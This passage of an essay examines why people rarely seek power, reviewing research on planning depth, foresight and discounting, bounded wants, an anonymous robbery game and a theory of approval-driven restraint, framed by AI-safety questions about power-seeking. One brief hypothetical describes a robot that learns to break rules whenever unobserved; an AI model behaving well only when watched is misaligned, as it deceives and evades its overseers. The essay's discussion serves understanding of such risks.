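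Most people who might seek power would be doing it for the first time, so evidence about how beginners plan is relevant. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 302 people who played one another at a selection of 40 unfamiliar board games, with only one round of each. A model that looks one move ahead, and rates each move by how much it helps the player and hinders the opponent, predicted people's choices better than a model that searches about five moves deep. When the researchers modelled each player as a mixture of these two models and random play, the one-move model got more than half the weight for 243 of the 302 players. Deeper search did about as well as the one-move model only late in the games, perhaps because fewer moves were left to consider.

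When people look only one move ahead, they may be unable to look further or may see no need to. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, analysed 65 people who tried to collect all the gems on a grid without crossing any point twice. Some of the 90 puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared people's initial plans with those of eight computer planners that differed only in how far ahead they planned. At each level of difficulty, the planner that best matched people was the shallowest one that could solve the puzzles. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) also found that people adapt their planning to the effort it takes, and that they do so in a broadly optimal way, with some systematic deviations.

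This complicates the foresight hypothesis. If people plan only as far as they need to, someone who has never planned a route to power may never have wanted anything that required one. Her shallow planning would then result from her modest goals and would not be the reason for her restraint. But the puzzles showed players the whole grid, so they could see that a simple approach would fail. Ruth has no such view of the council, so she may not notice that her yearly letter achieves nothing.

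Eluchans and colleagues cite classic studies in which top chess players looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average, and another in which grandmasters looked 13.8 moves ahead. Even 13.8 moves may cover only the next hour, whereas joining a pension scheme is a single decision that matters for 40 years. Planning depth on a board is therefore weak evidence of the planning horizon that made such a difference to Daniel. It may also be weak evidence of how people deal with each other, which is one reason to look at how chess players choose in bargaining-like games.

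### A patient person who cannot see clearly

Economists study horizons more directly by offering people a choice between some money now and more money later. Most people act as if the later money counts for less, and economists have usually treated this discounting as a preference. But Gabaix and Laibson's *Myopia and Discounting* (2022) shows that someone who cares about the future as much as the present can behave the same way, only because the future is hard to imagine accurately.

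Suppose an event will happen in $t$ years and its true value to a person is $u$. She does not know $u$, so she imagines the event and forms a rough estimate, $s$, which is $u$ plus random error. The estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the error tends to be larger for more distant events. In the simplest version of the model, the error's variance is $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$, which is proportional to the delay.

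She also has some idea of what events like this are usually worth. Their average value is $\mu$, and their values vary around it with variance $\sigma_u^2$. These prior beliefs are useful because her impression is unreliable. The best she can do is to combine the two, and to rely more on her prior beliefs when the event is further away. Bayes' rule gives the exact weights, and her estimate comes out as

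$$\hat{u} = \mu + \frac{s - \mu}{1 + \alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

If she expects events of this kind to be worth nothing on average, then $\mu$ is zero. Her errors cancel out over many estimates, so her average estimate is $u/(1+\alpha t)$. When $\alpha$ is 0.1, something ten years away seems worth half its true value, and something 30 years away seems worth a quarter. Anyone who saw only her choices would conclude that she cared less about the future. They would even find the hyperbolic pattern that economists often see in experiments, in which the discount rate starts high and falls with distance. But if she could see the future perfectly, $\alpha$ would be zero and she wouldn't discount at all.

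Over 40 years, power improved Daniel's chance of keeping his comfortable life by 0.37, well above the 0.2 he would give up for it. Suppose he cares about all 40 years equally but foresees them poorly, with $\alpha$ at 0.1, and assumes by default that precautions make no difference. On average, the gain will look to him like 0.37 divided by 5, or about 0.07, so he will keep his Sundays. If a good adviser brought $\alpha$ down to 0.01, the gain would look like 0.37 divided by 1.4, or about 0.26, and he would buy the shares. His values are the same in both cases, though in the first an observer would probably have said that he lives for the present. So when people seem indifferent to their future, the reason may be poor foresight rather than their values.

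People with poor foresight can miss dangers as well as opportunities. Gabaix and Laibson describe a driver who notices a pothole in the distance. Steering around it would do her 2 units of harm, and hitting it would do 4. But she cannot see it well, and most potholes do about 1 unit of harm, so on average she estimates the harm at 1.3 and drives into it. Someone who seeks high office may fail to foresee a scandal in the same way.

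Estimates of distant events also shrink towards whatever a person already expects, which may not be zero. For example, a man might believe that powerful jobs have an average value of 1, meaning they are usually pleasant, and be considering one that would make him miserable, with a value of −1. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, he will on average value the job at 0 when it is ten years away and at about 0.33 when it is 20 years away. He would be less interested in power if he could see further. The model therefore predicts that poor foresight restrains people only if their prior beliefs about power are less favourable than the truth, and we can't learn from the model whether they are.

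Considerable evidence suggests that foresight affects patience. Gabaix and Laibson point out that people discount less if they have higher IQ scores or get more time to think. The link with IQ is hard to interpret, since intelligent people might also care more about their future. A more useful study, by Jeffrey Liebman and Erzo Luttmer, comes close to the counterfactual test. They gave older workers a pamphlet explaining how much their Social Security payments would rise if they retired later. A year afterwards, the share in work was four percentage points higher, though most people's decisions stayed the same. The pamphlet is unlikely to have changed anybody's values, so some of the workers had presumably been planning to retire early because they did not know what it would cost them.

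In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value both delayed payments and immediate payments that "shrank" several times. For example, $50 shrunk 12 times by 4% each time is worth about $31. Patience has nothing to do with the answer because the money is paid straight away, yet people's choices followed nearly the same hyperbolic pattern as with real delays. They undervalued money that shrank a few times and overvalued money that shrank many times. Those who made bigger mistakes on this task also tended to show the pattern more strongly with real delays (a correlation of 0.34).

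This is strong evidence that some apparent impatience about money is difficulty with the calculation, but it does not show that all of it is. People could still have a steady preference for having things sooner, and Gabaix and Laibson expect true impatience to exist alongside the effects of poor foresight.

Foresight is also hard to separate from values because how carefully people imagine the future may depend on how much is at stake. *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) extends the model by letting people decide how hard to think, since imagining the future precisely takes effort that makes sense only for large rewards. In this version, $\alpha$ is inversely proportional to the size of the reward, so a reward ten times as large loses its apparent value a tenth as fast. This fits the common finding that people are more patient about large sums. In data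 from 1,284 people, the extended model did better than several standard alternatives, but in the paper's own experiment with 221 people, a more conventional model had the strongest support.

If Gershman and Bhui are right, people see most clearly the futures that matter most to them. Somebody who expects to enjoy power, for example, will imagine a career in politics in detail. Ruth's idea of the council could then be vague because she doesn't much want to be on it. But she could also be underestimating how much she would gain from a seat, in which case she would never think hard enough to find out.

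### From a good intention to a finished plan

Even somebody who wants power may never look for a good way to get it. In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon (2010) argues that people generally pursue their goals in much less effective ways than they could find if they tried. She compares this to a child who fails a calculus test. Most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides an untaught child to the right ones, so we need not suppose that the child is afraid of success. Most ways of pursuing a goal are also ineffective, and Salamon thinks neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that work.

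She says people rarely think to ask exactly what they are trying to achieve or how they would know if they had achieved it. They seldom find out how others have done it, test unfamiliar methods and then put most of their effort into what works best. Instead, they act from habit or do something that feels related to the goal. Her examples include people who train for years for a career "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries, and people who type all day with two fingers but never try a typing course.

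These examples support the foresight hypothesis because they have nothing to do with scruples. Nobody has a moral objection to looking up salaries. If people neglect such easy steps towards goals they openly have, they are unlikely to be much better at finding routes to power. Ruth's yearly letter is the kind of habit Salamon describes.

However, Salamon's essay gives no data, and she is only guessing when she says that perhaps 5% of people could even see the use of these habits once someone pointed them out. Some of her examples may also show that people do not want what they say they want. The trainee may care more about an interesting job than about the money, and the typist may already be fast enough. Salamon allows for this, since her list includes checking that a goal is really one's own.

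She also describes how people fail to carry out their plans. They can understand that a glass floor is safe and still be afraid to walk on it, or know that exercise would serve their goals and still not feel like doing it. In her view, the part of the mind that reasons about goals has limited influence over the part that drives behaviour. Ruth could therefore find the perfect plan for getting onto the council and still spend her evenings watching television.

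Psychologists have measured this kind of failure. Sheeran and Webb (2016) report an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they later do, based on ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. That is a strong correlation by the standards of psychology, but intentions still account for only about 28% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation also cannot show that intentions cause behaviour, since people may intend to do what they usually do anyway.

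In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36. Strengthening Ruth's intention to stand for the council would therefore make her more likely to stand, but by less than the change in her intention would suggest.

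Poor foresight may again explain some of this gap. Suppose Ruth has to choose between evenings at home, worth 6 to her, and canvassing for a seat that would be worth 10 but come ten months later. Take $\alpha$ to be 0.1 again, but per month. When the evenings are still 20 months away, they seem worth 2 and the seat seems worth 2.5, so she resolves to canvass. When the first evening arrives, she can see exactly how pleasant it will be, but the seat is still ten months off and seems worth only 5, so she stays at home.

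On Gabaix and Laibson's account, Ruth has no problem with self-control, although her behavior looks like weak will. She does what seems best to her each time, and would not pay anyone to hold her to her resolution. Gabaix and Laibson think this may help explain why people so rarely buy products whose only purpose is to bind them to their plans. If they are right, better foresight would also prevent some failures that look like failures of execution.

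People carry out their plans better when they decide in advance when, where and how to act, in the form "if situation Y arises, I will do X", instead of just resolving to reach a goal. This technique, which psychologists call an implementation intention, doesn't try to change what people want. Ruth might decide that when she gets home on a Tuesday, she will put on her other coat and knock on ten doors. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests and found an average improvement of 0.65 standard deviations, enough to put the average person with such a plan ahead of about 74% of those without one.

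*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a larger review, covers 642 tests and reports average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the type of outcome. The effects were larger when people rehearsed their plans and when they were highly motivated. The technique therefore seems likely to help an ambitious person who keeps putting things off, but there is no reason to think it would make a contented person ambitious.

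Small failures matter more when a plan takes many years. If somebody has a 90% chance of sticking to a plan in any given year, and drops it for good the first time she slips, her chance of still following it after 20 years is only 12%. If better habits raise the yearly chance to 97%, her chance of lasting 20 years rises to 54%. Real people can start again after a lapse, and they usually have help. A party can remind its candidates to canvass, and the hope of other people's approval can keep someone working for years. So this calculation exaggerates how fragile long plans are, but it shows why a slow route to power might be especially difficult for a person with ordinary self-control.

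### Wanting power without planning for it

People can pursue something without planning for it. Hunger makes people eat long before starvation becomes a danger, even if they know nothing about calories. If people have a similar appetite for power, poor foresight might do little to stop them from seeking it.

Jacob Cannell (2022) makes an argument of this kind in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an essay mainly about designing safe AI. In evolutionary terms, an animal's goal is to leave descendants, but for a human baby, reproduction is so far off that no brain could plan every step towards it. More control over one's surroundings helps with almost all of those steps. Cannell therefore thinks that evolution gave people a direct desire for such control, and that this desire explains why they seek wealth, knowledge and social status, and even why they are curious and enjoy games.

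The idea has a mathematical form, which Cannell takes from a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin and colleagues. An agent's empowerment is the largest amount of information that its actions can carry about what happens next:

$$\max_{p(a)} I(A; S').$$

Here $A$ is what the agent does, $S'$ is the state of the world some time later, and $I$ measures in bits how much one could learn about $S'$ from knowing $A$. The agent gets the maximum by choosing the best mixture of actions, $p(a)$. If every action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. A prisoner who can bring about only 4 states has 2 bits of empowerment, while someone who can bring about 1,024 has 10. Unlike the POWER that Turner and colleagues define, this measure is defined without reference to goals. Cannell lists simulated agents that pursue only empowerment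 and still learn to use keys, escape from predators and move to the middle of a room.

If Cannell is right, the foresight hypothesis gets the effect of limited foresight backwards. Evolution would have given people a desire for power because they could not work out its uses for themselves. A child who insists on leading every game, for example, has not considered where this might get him. Bostrom's observation that people gather far more than they need, largely for status, also fits this account.

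However, if nearly everybody has a strong built-in desire for power, it is hard to see why so many people settle for so little of it. Cannell asks who would not want more wealth, health and power, apart from the effects of "some culture specific social stigmas", but those stigmas may be a large part of the reason. He also makes exceptions for sexual attraction and for love and empathy, which tie people to their families and allies. These exceptions leave plenty of room for bounded values. He bases his argument on what evolution would probably have produced and does not measure how much power people want.

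People who want control still need foresight. Cannell acknowledges that nobody could calculate their empowerment exactly over long periods, so a real brain would have to rely on rough signs of it, such as owning things or being listened to. He describes an experiment in which Franzmeyer and colleagues built a program to keep another agent's options open. When the program planned far enough ahead, it moved aside so that the other agent could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. With a shorter planning horizon, it blocked the tunnel, because the other agent's immediate options would have shrunk if it had gone in. People with a strong desire for control but little foresight might make a similar mistake, such as concentrating on winning arguments at work and never taking the dull training course that leads to running the company.

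Someone who wants status could still gain a lot of it if each step were pleasant in itself. Suppose Ruth's friend likes being listened to. The friend joins the parents' committee at her children's school and enjoys it, so she agrees to chair it. A local party then offers her a safe seat on the council, and ten years later she is mayor. Like the beginners in Collins and colleagues' games, she has never looked more than one move ahead. Poor foresight would have stopped her only if she had first had to give up something she liked, such as her income or free time, for a reward she could not yet imagine.

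Looking at where people stop gaining power seems a better way to separate the two explanations than measuring how well they plan. If poor foresight mainly restrains people, they should keep gaining power while each step is rewarding and stop when the next one requires a long sacrifice. If their values restrain them, many should stop even when the next step would be easy and pleasant. We can't tell which happens from the planning experiments, because participants played for small sums or points and were not offered power over anyone. Someone refusing a promotion that would bring more influence, better pay and no extra hours would be much better evidence, since seeing the offer's benefits takes very little foresight.

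## How much people want when obstacles are set aside

Psychologists have asked people how much money they would want if getting it took no effort. Most name a limited sum, but it is usually far more than they have, so the limits on what they want explain only part of their restraint.

### Choosing between eight lotteries

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their "absolutely ideal life" and consider how much money they wanted in it. Each person then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with each prize ten times the last, from $10,000 to $100 billion. The largest prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

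The researchers used lotteries because people who simply name a sum might be thinking of the long hours, risky investments or even crimes it would take to get it (Bain, 2022, *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*). Participants knew that the odds were the same in every lottery, so a bigger prize was no harder to win.

Fewer than 25% of people chose $100 billion, and the share ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, according to Bain in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* Everybody should have chosen $100 billion if everybody wanted as much money as possible. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less.

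When participants chose among prizes of different sizes, few picked the smallest. Choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, and hardly anyone chose $1 billion, but the numbers rose again for the largest prize, $100 billion. Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, reports that 32% of Americans in the first of the project's two studies chose it. If everyone had been working out how much they could use, we would expect the numbers to keep falling as the prizes grew. Instead, most participants seem to have had a rough sum in mind, while a minority wanted whatever the largest prize was. People in this minority tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence.

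How modest the typical answer is depends on the prize. Quartz repeats the study's illustration that $1 million gives a 38-year-old who lives to 78 only $25,000 a year. By the same calculation, $10 million gives $250,000 a year. Most people have much less than either amount saved, so a limit at this level can't explain why they don't try to become richer. Suppose Daniel, who works at the printing firm, chooses the $1 million prize and has $40,000 in the bank. His choice helps explain why he has never tried to found a billion-dollar company. But he would still like another $960,000, so something other than contentment must be keeping him from pursuing it.

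### Why turn down free money?

The choice of a smaller prize is also harder to explain than it seems. Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, someone who needs only $10 million has no reason to turn down $100 billion if she can keep $10 million and give away the rest. If she cares about anything beyond her own comfort, such as a clean river, she should prefer the larger prize.

A respondent who chose $10 million over $100 billion may have had reasons other than limited foresight. She may expect great wealth to bring trouble, such as begging letters, kidnappers or lawsuits between her children. She may think that nobody should have so much, or not want to look greedy, even in an anonymous survey. Or she may have answered only the question, which was about the money she wanted in her ideal life and not about what she would do with a surplus. But she may also have chosen $10 million because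 she never thought of what the other $99.99 billion could do.

After choosing, participants described the most important change they would make with the money. Those who had chosen $100 billion were more likely to mention social problems, but most of them still said they would spend it on themselves, and their answers about values showed no greater concern for other people. People with expensive plans for the world may have chosen the largest prize because they needed it, or people may have chosen it first and then looked for a use big enough to justify it. We can't tell which, because participants described their plans only after they had chosen.

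### People who already have most of what they want

People can easily be modest about imagined prizes, but the economist Richard Easterlin concluded that they do not stop wanting things as they actually get richer. He used a large American survey from 1975 to 1991 in which respondents were shown a list of ten desirable things, such as a second car, travel and a vacation home. They were asked which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin found that people wanted about two more than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

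Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same survey and reached a different conclusion. About a third of people had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. This analysis used all 11,865 participants, whereas the earlier ones had relied on selected age groups and years and sometimes used education as a stand-in for income.

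A list of ten things cannot show that someone wants nothing else, since a man with a second car and a vacation home may still want a yacht. Journal reviewers made this objection, and Bain complains that they did not hold the same list against Easterlin. The complaint is fair, but it does not answer the objection. The survey's questions about wealth are more helpful, because money can buy things that are not on the list. Only about half of the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. However, these questions did not set obstacles aside, so some people may have said no because of the work involved.

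The share who wanted wealth also rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain links this to cuts in public services, which left people more reliant on their own money. If he is right, the rise may have had little to do with greed. People would have needed more money for the same security as before, much as Daniel needs more power when his job is less safe.

Studies of well-being give some reason to doubt that people know where their own limits are. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, compared rich and poor people, and rich and poor countries, and found no income beyond which well-being stopped rising. The relationship was roughly linear-log, so each doubling of income goes with about the same improvement in well-being, whether from $50,000 to $100,000 a year or from $500,000 to $1 million.

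Somebody who thinks that $10 million would give her everything may therefore be wrong. But the same pattern gives her a good reason to stop seeking more money at some point, because each further improvement takes twice as much extra money as the last. If the effort of earning a dollar stays roughly the same, she will eventually have better things to do, even though more money would still help her. The comparison is mostly between different people, and happier people may earn more for other reasons.

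### Enough health, freedom and intelligence

People also set limits on things other than money. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?* (2018), Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions to choose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages clustered between 70 and 80. More than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness. A second study, with 5,650 people in 27 countries, found similar averages.

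Some of these answers are not very surprising. The top of the happiness scale meant "only happiness, no sadness ever", and a person might reasonably want to be sad at a funeral. The answers about intelligence and length of life matter more, because thinking better and staying alive are on Bostrom's list of things that help with almost any goal. Participants could also give any number for these two.

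When people in the first study could choose their own IQ, the average choice was about 123, after the researchers capped a few enormous answers at 228. The average IQ is 100, and the diagram shown to participants labelled 160 "exceptionally gifted". So on average, people wanted to be cleverer than most others, but less clever than they could have chosen to be. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. When participants imagined a pill that would keep them young for ever, the median rose to 120, and 29% wanted to live for ever.

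These results are good evidence that people do not automatically ask for the maximum of everything useful, but they do not show that people have considered what they are turning down. For example, someone with an ordinary IQ may find it hard to imagine what she could do with a much higher one, and might think mainly of drawbacks such as being lonely or socially awkward.

Ideals also vary with culture. Hornsey and colleagues expected more moderate answers where Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism has had a strong influence, because these traditions tend to treat good and bad experiences as parts of a whole. Answers were more moderate in these places, though the differences were fairly small for most questions. The largest difference was in how long people wanted to live with the pill, a median of 100 years in these places and 150 elsewhere. The two groups are unlikely to differ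 that much in how well they imagine the future, so at least some of this difference probably comes from values.

### Being in charge and being left alone

People may want money without wanting to be in charge of anybody. Lammers, Stoker and colleagues (2016), in *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?*, distinguish two things that a powerful position can offer: influence over other people, and autonomy, which means freedom from other people's influence. A manager may be happier about having fewer people who can tell her what to do than about being able to direct her staff.

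Across nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people who experienced power as autonomy had a stronger desire for it, but those who experienced it as influence did not. Gaining autonomy, but not influence, reduced people's desire for power.

Influence did not satisfy people, and the likelier explanation is that most of them wanted something else, rather than that they can never get enough influence. If they had craved influence, those who saw power as a source of it should have wanted power more, and they didn't.

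This matters for restraint because a person can get a good deal of autonomy without having power over anyone. If Ruth is tired of her manager at the bus company, she could buy a taxi. She would then have less reason to want her manager's job, and better foresight need not change that. But autonomy sometimes requires power over others. Hobbes's peaceful neighbours also wanted to be left alone, and had to conquer other people to make sure they would be.

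Other experiments have tested whether people will give something up for control. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of their subjects valued the right to make a decision for its own sake, beyond anything they gained by using it. If Daniel owned the printing firm, he might likewise insist on choosing the paper supplier himself, even if his partner would choose just as well and save him an afternoon.

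This gives some support to Cannell's suggestion that people want control directly, without working out what it is for. But Daniel's insistence could come from a wish to decide for his partner or from a dislike of his partner deciding for him. Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman (2020) looked for the first motive in *Preferences for Power* and found that a substantial minority of people would accept lower pay to decide what somebody else earned, although this power brought them no other benefit.

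So some people do want power over others for its own sake, and they could easily go unnoticed in Lammers and colleagues' results for people in general. They may matter a great deal in politics, since they are the most likely to stand for office. But people who like setting a stranger's pay in a laboratory may not like running a committee, where the other members can argue with them.

### The Big Robber Game

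Surveys ask what people would like to have, and people lose nothing by answering modestly. They behave less modestly when real money is at stake. The University of Zurich's *Generous with Individuals and Selfish to the Masses* describes an experiment by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and his team in which students could take money from many people at once. The team put 640 students into groups of 32, and everyone earned some money. Half of each group then became robbers, who could each take nothing, a tenth, a third or half of what the other 16 people had earned. The choices were anonymous, and the researchers carried out one robber's choice in each group. Taking half brought in about €100.

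In *From Individual Choices to the 4-Eyes-Principle*, Bachler, Holzknecht and colleagues (2024) report the original results and those of their own online replication, which also used students.

| Amount taken from each victim | Original study (320 robbers) | Replication (119 robbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 (2%) | 0 |
| A tenth | 47 (15%) | 13 (11%) |
| A third | 86 (27%) | 25 (21%) |
| Half | 180 (56%) | 81 (68%) |

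*Selfish to the Masses*, the researchers' account of the experiment, reports that some of the original robbers would have liked to take more than the half they were allowed. Bachler and colleagues also ran a version in which robbers could take everything. Students who decided alone took 69% on average and finance professionals took 64%, but this difference disappeared in nearly every analysis that controlled for factors such as age, sex and political views. The average robber still left the victims about a third of their money.

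The original robbers were not unusually selfish. In games with one partner, they mostly shared money and returned trust. *Selfish to the Masses* explains the contrast with simple arithmetic. Suppose a student has €10 to divide with a partner who has nothing. If she keeps it all, she has 100% of the money and her partner has 0%. Now suppose that she and 16 victims have €10 each, and she takes half of what each victim has. She ends up with €90 of the €170, or about 53%, and each victim has €5, or about 3%. She has gained €80, yet the gap between her share and a victim's is half what it was in the first game. Someone who dislikes inequality but also likes money could reasonably share in the first game and steal in the second.

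The game required almost no foresight or perseverance, because the robbers could see what they would gain and had to make only one choice. If most people firmly objected to taking what others had earned, most of the robbers should have refused, but only 2% did. This counts against the view that scruples explain most human restraint, though robbery was a permitted move in the game, and people may have stronger moral objections to it elsewhere.

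However, this result is not evidence that people's wants are unlimited. A student whose ideal life would cost $1 million still has a use for €100, so she can choose the $1 million lottery and rob all 16 victims without contradicting herself. To find out whether robbers ever have enough, the researchers would have to offer sums large enough to satisfy them, which would be very expensive.

The experiment created the opportunity as well as pointing it out, so the result does not show that these students would already have sought such gains if they had noticed them. Outside the laboratory, even careful planning would not have let them anonymously take half the earnings of 16 strangers without any risk of punishment. The game therefore has the same problem as Carlsmith's cheque, because it removes several obstacles at once.

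Barratt (2021), in *We're more likely to steal from large groups than from individuals*, reports that the robbers who took the most chose faster than those who took a third. This might mean that they felt less of a moral struggle, but Bachler and colleagues did not find the difference in decision times in their replication.

### Have people thought about what they are turning down?

Suppose Ruth takes part in the lottery survey and chooses $1 million. She is thinking of a cottage by the river and some money for her grandchildren. It doesn't occur to her that with $100 million she could buy the dye works and close it, so she misses that the larger prize would do more for something she cares about. A researcher would count her as a person with limited wants, but she chose the smaller prize because she hadn't thought about it for long enough.

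The main objection to using surveys as evidence of bounded values is that people may say they want little because they fail to imagine what having more could be like. Fight Aging!'s *A Failure of the Imagination when it comes to Human Longevity* (2018) makes this objection in its title, about the people who wanted to live to 120 and no longer. Hornsey and colleagues' own results give it some support. A promise of lasting youth raised the median by 30 years, so many people had presumably pictured extra years of frailty when they first answered. Similarly, a person who says she doesn't want $100 billion may be picturing a lonely life in a guarded mansion.

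The pill changed what a longer life would be like, though, and did not help people think about it more clearly. Even with the pill, most people did not want to live forever. Some may have failed to imagine what they would do with the time, but it seems unlikely that all of them did.

Education made no meaningful difference to the prizes that people chose. It was also unrelated to their ideal levels of health, freedom and happiness, though more educated people wanted slightly higher IQs. This is weak evidence against the objection that modest answers come mainly from a lack of imagination. Educated people have probably read about more things that money can do, so if the objection were right, we might expect them to want more. But education doesn't generally teach people what to do with a billion dollars, and hardly anyone has experience of having that much.

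Younger people were more likely to choose $100 billion, but this is also hard to interpret. They may want more because they have more years ahead of them to provide for. Or they may know less about what wealth does to families, in which case better foresight would lower their answers.

A better survey would vary only how well people understand the prizes. Before anyone mentioned money, researchers could ask participants what they would most like to change in their own lives or in the world, and how much each change mattered to them. Ruth would list the river and her grandchildren. The researchers would then randomly assign people to three groups. In the first, an adviser would go through each person's list and explain what each prize could and could not do for the things on it, including the trouble the prize might bring. People in the second group would spend the same amount of time thinking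 alone about the prizes. People in the third would talk to an adviser about something irrelevant, such as local history.

Everybody would then choose a prize, knowing they could secretly give away as much of it as they liked before anyone found out they had won. This rule removes most of the drawbacks of winning too much. It also makes clear to participants that the question is which prize they would take, not how rich they would like to be.

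If limited foresight explains the modest answers, people who had talked through their own goals with the adviser should choose much larger prizes than people who had talked about local history. If people who had been left to think on their own also chose larger prizes, the original participants had probably just answered too quickly. If all three groups still mostly chose $10 million or less, it would be hard to argue that participants had overlooked the uses of money. If 25% of the local history group chose $100 billion, the researchers would need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in one of the others. That is 3,750 people in total, about half as many as Bain and Bongiorno surveyed.

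The adviser could also give people new wants, as Rousseau would have predicted, or make them feel they ought to have grander ones. To check, the researchers could ask everyone for their goals and their choice of prize again a month later. If Ruth still cared about the same river and the same grandchildren, and still wanted $100 million instead of $1 million, better foresight would be the natural explanation. If she had since decided to end world hunger, it would be much harder to tell whether the adviser had changed her foresight or her wants.

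Even then, the survey would have measured a desire for money, and Ruth might happily buy the dye works but hate running the council. The researchers could repeat the survey with positions instead of prizes, from a seat on a parish committee to the head of a national government, all with the same pay and hours. They would also need to tell participants that they could resign at any time. Otherwise, people who declined a position because they wanted their evenings free in ten years' time would seem uninterested in power.

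## Moral and social objections to the means

Suppose Ruth discovers an easy way onto the council. The sitting councillor has missed six months of meetings because he is nursing his dying wife, and under the council's rules a single complaint would remove him. No other candidate is ready, so Ruth would almost certainly replace him. She understands all this and has the complaint form, but she doesn't file it.

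Ruth has the foresight and the opportunity, and filling in a form takes no perseverance. She may have a moral objection, that it would be wrong to treat a grieving man like that, or a social one, that she doesn't want to be known in town as the woman who did it. Only the social objection should disappear if she could complain anonymously. But the two may have a common origin, which would explain why people sometimes behave well even when nobody could find out.

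### Approval from people who are not there

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for what it can teach us about AI safety, expects powerful AI systems to be ruthless, so he needs to explain why people mostly aren't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he attributes the difference to a human motive he calls Approval Reward.

Byrnes thinks of the brain as learning from dozens of built-in rewards and punishments, such as pain and the pleasure of eating when hungry. One of them depends on other people. When Ruth and her sister are talking and paying attention to each other, Ruth feels good if her sister seems pleased and bad if her sister seems upset. Ruth therefore wants her sister to like both her and what she is doing.

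The feeling then spreads to similar situations, including ones where Ruth only imagines what her sister would think. She can feel a little of her sister's approval while alone in her kitchen, by doing something her sister would admire. This is how Byrnes explains the pride people take in following norms when nobody is watching. He thinks it probably happens to most people thousands of times a day.

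He contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He argues that the robot would learn to want to be noticed following the rules and would break them whenever it could go unseen. A person's reward also responds to thoughts. As soon as Ruth considers sending the complaint, she pictures her sister hearing about it, and the plan already feels bad. An anonymous form doesn't help much, because Ruth would still know about the complaint even if her sister didn't.

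A cleverer plan can avoid real disapproval by keeping people from finding out, but imagined disapproval occurs even when the plan works perfectly. If Ruth is restrained only by the fear of gossip, better foresight could free her to complain, but it might make no difference if she is restrained by shame.

Approval Reward doesn't always restrain people, though. Byrnes thinks it also makes them seek credit and status, so its effect on ambition depends on whom they want to impress. Ruth's friends might find it embarrassing and presumptuous for her to put her face on a leaflet. That fear of looking pushy could help to explain why so few people try the slow, honest routes to power. If her friends were party activists, the same motive might lead her to stand for office.

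Byrnes gives "earning to give", which means taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money, as an example of an honest plan that people distrusted. He says that most people who hear of it assume the donor really wants the salary and the status. The practice has become more common, which he thinks is probably because a community now admires it. That may be right, but the community also told people about an idea they might never have had, so some members may not have done it earlier because they hadn't thought of it, rather than because they lacked approval.

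### What is conjecture

People care a great deal about approval, and brain research provides good evidence that they value it much as they value food or money. The rest of the theory is less secure. Byrnes traces Approval Reward to a circuit centered on a few small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, but he describes these cell groups as hypothesized and says the details of how the reward works in humans are still unknown. His figure of thousands of rewards a day is a guess.

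Other researchers explain norms differently. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list theories based on reinforcement learning, on people's efforts to make the world predictable, on shared intentions and on mental mechanisms that evolved specially for norms. The closest to Byrnes's account is *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, which argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. That argument does not require a special circuit in the hypothalamus.

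In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes disputes the common view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for dealing with rules, and proposes a cultural explanation instead. If children learn nearly all their restraint from the people around them, a society that admired ruthlessness might produce much less of it. The origin of restraint matters less for the counterfactual test, because an objection to hurting the councillor can be part of Ruth's values whether she was born with it or learned it from her mother.

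A bigger problem is that the theory may be able to explain any behavior. Under the theory, if Ruth behaves well in private, she is enjoying imagined approval. If she does something everyone she knows would hate, she may be imagining the approval of a dead grandfather or a film character. To test the theory, we would need to find out, before she acts, whose opinion she cares about, and then predict what she will do.

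### Why an 18-year-old takes a chemistry class

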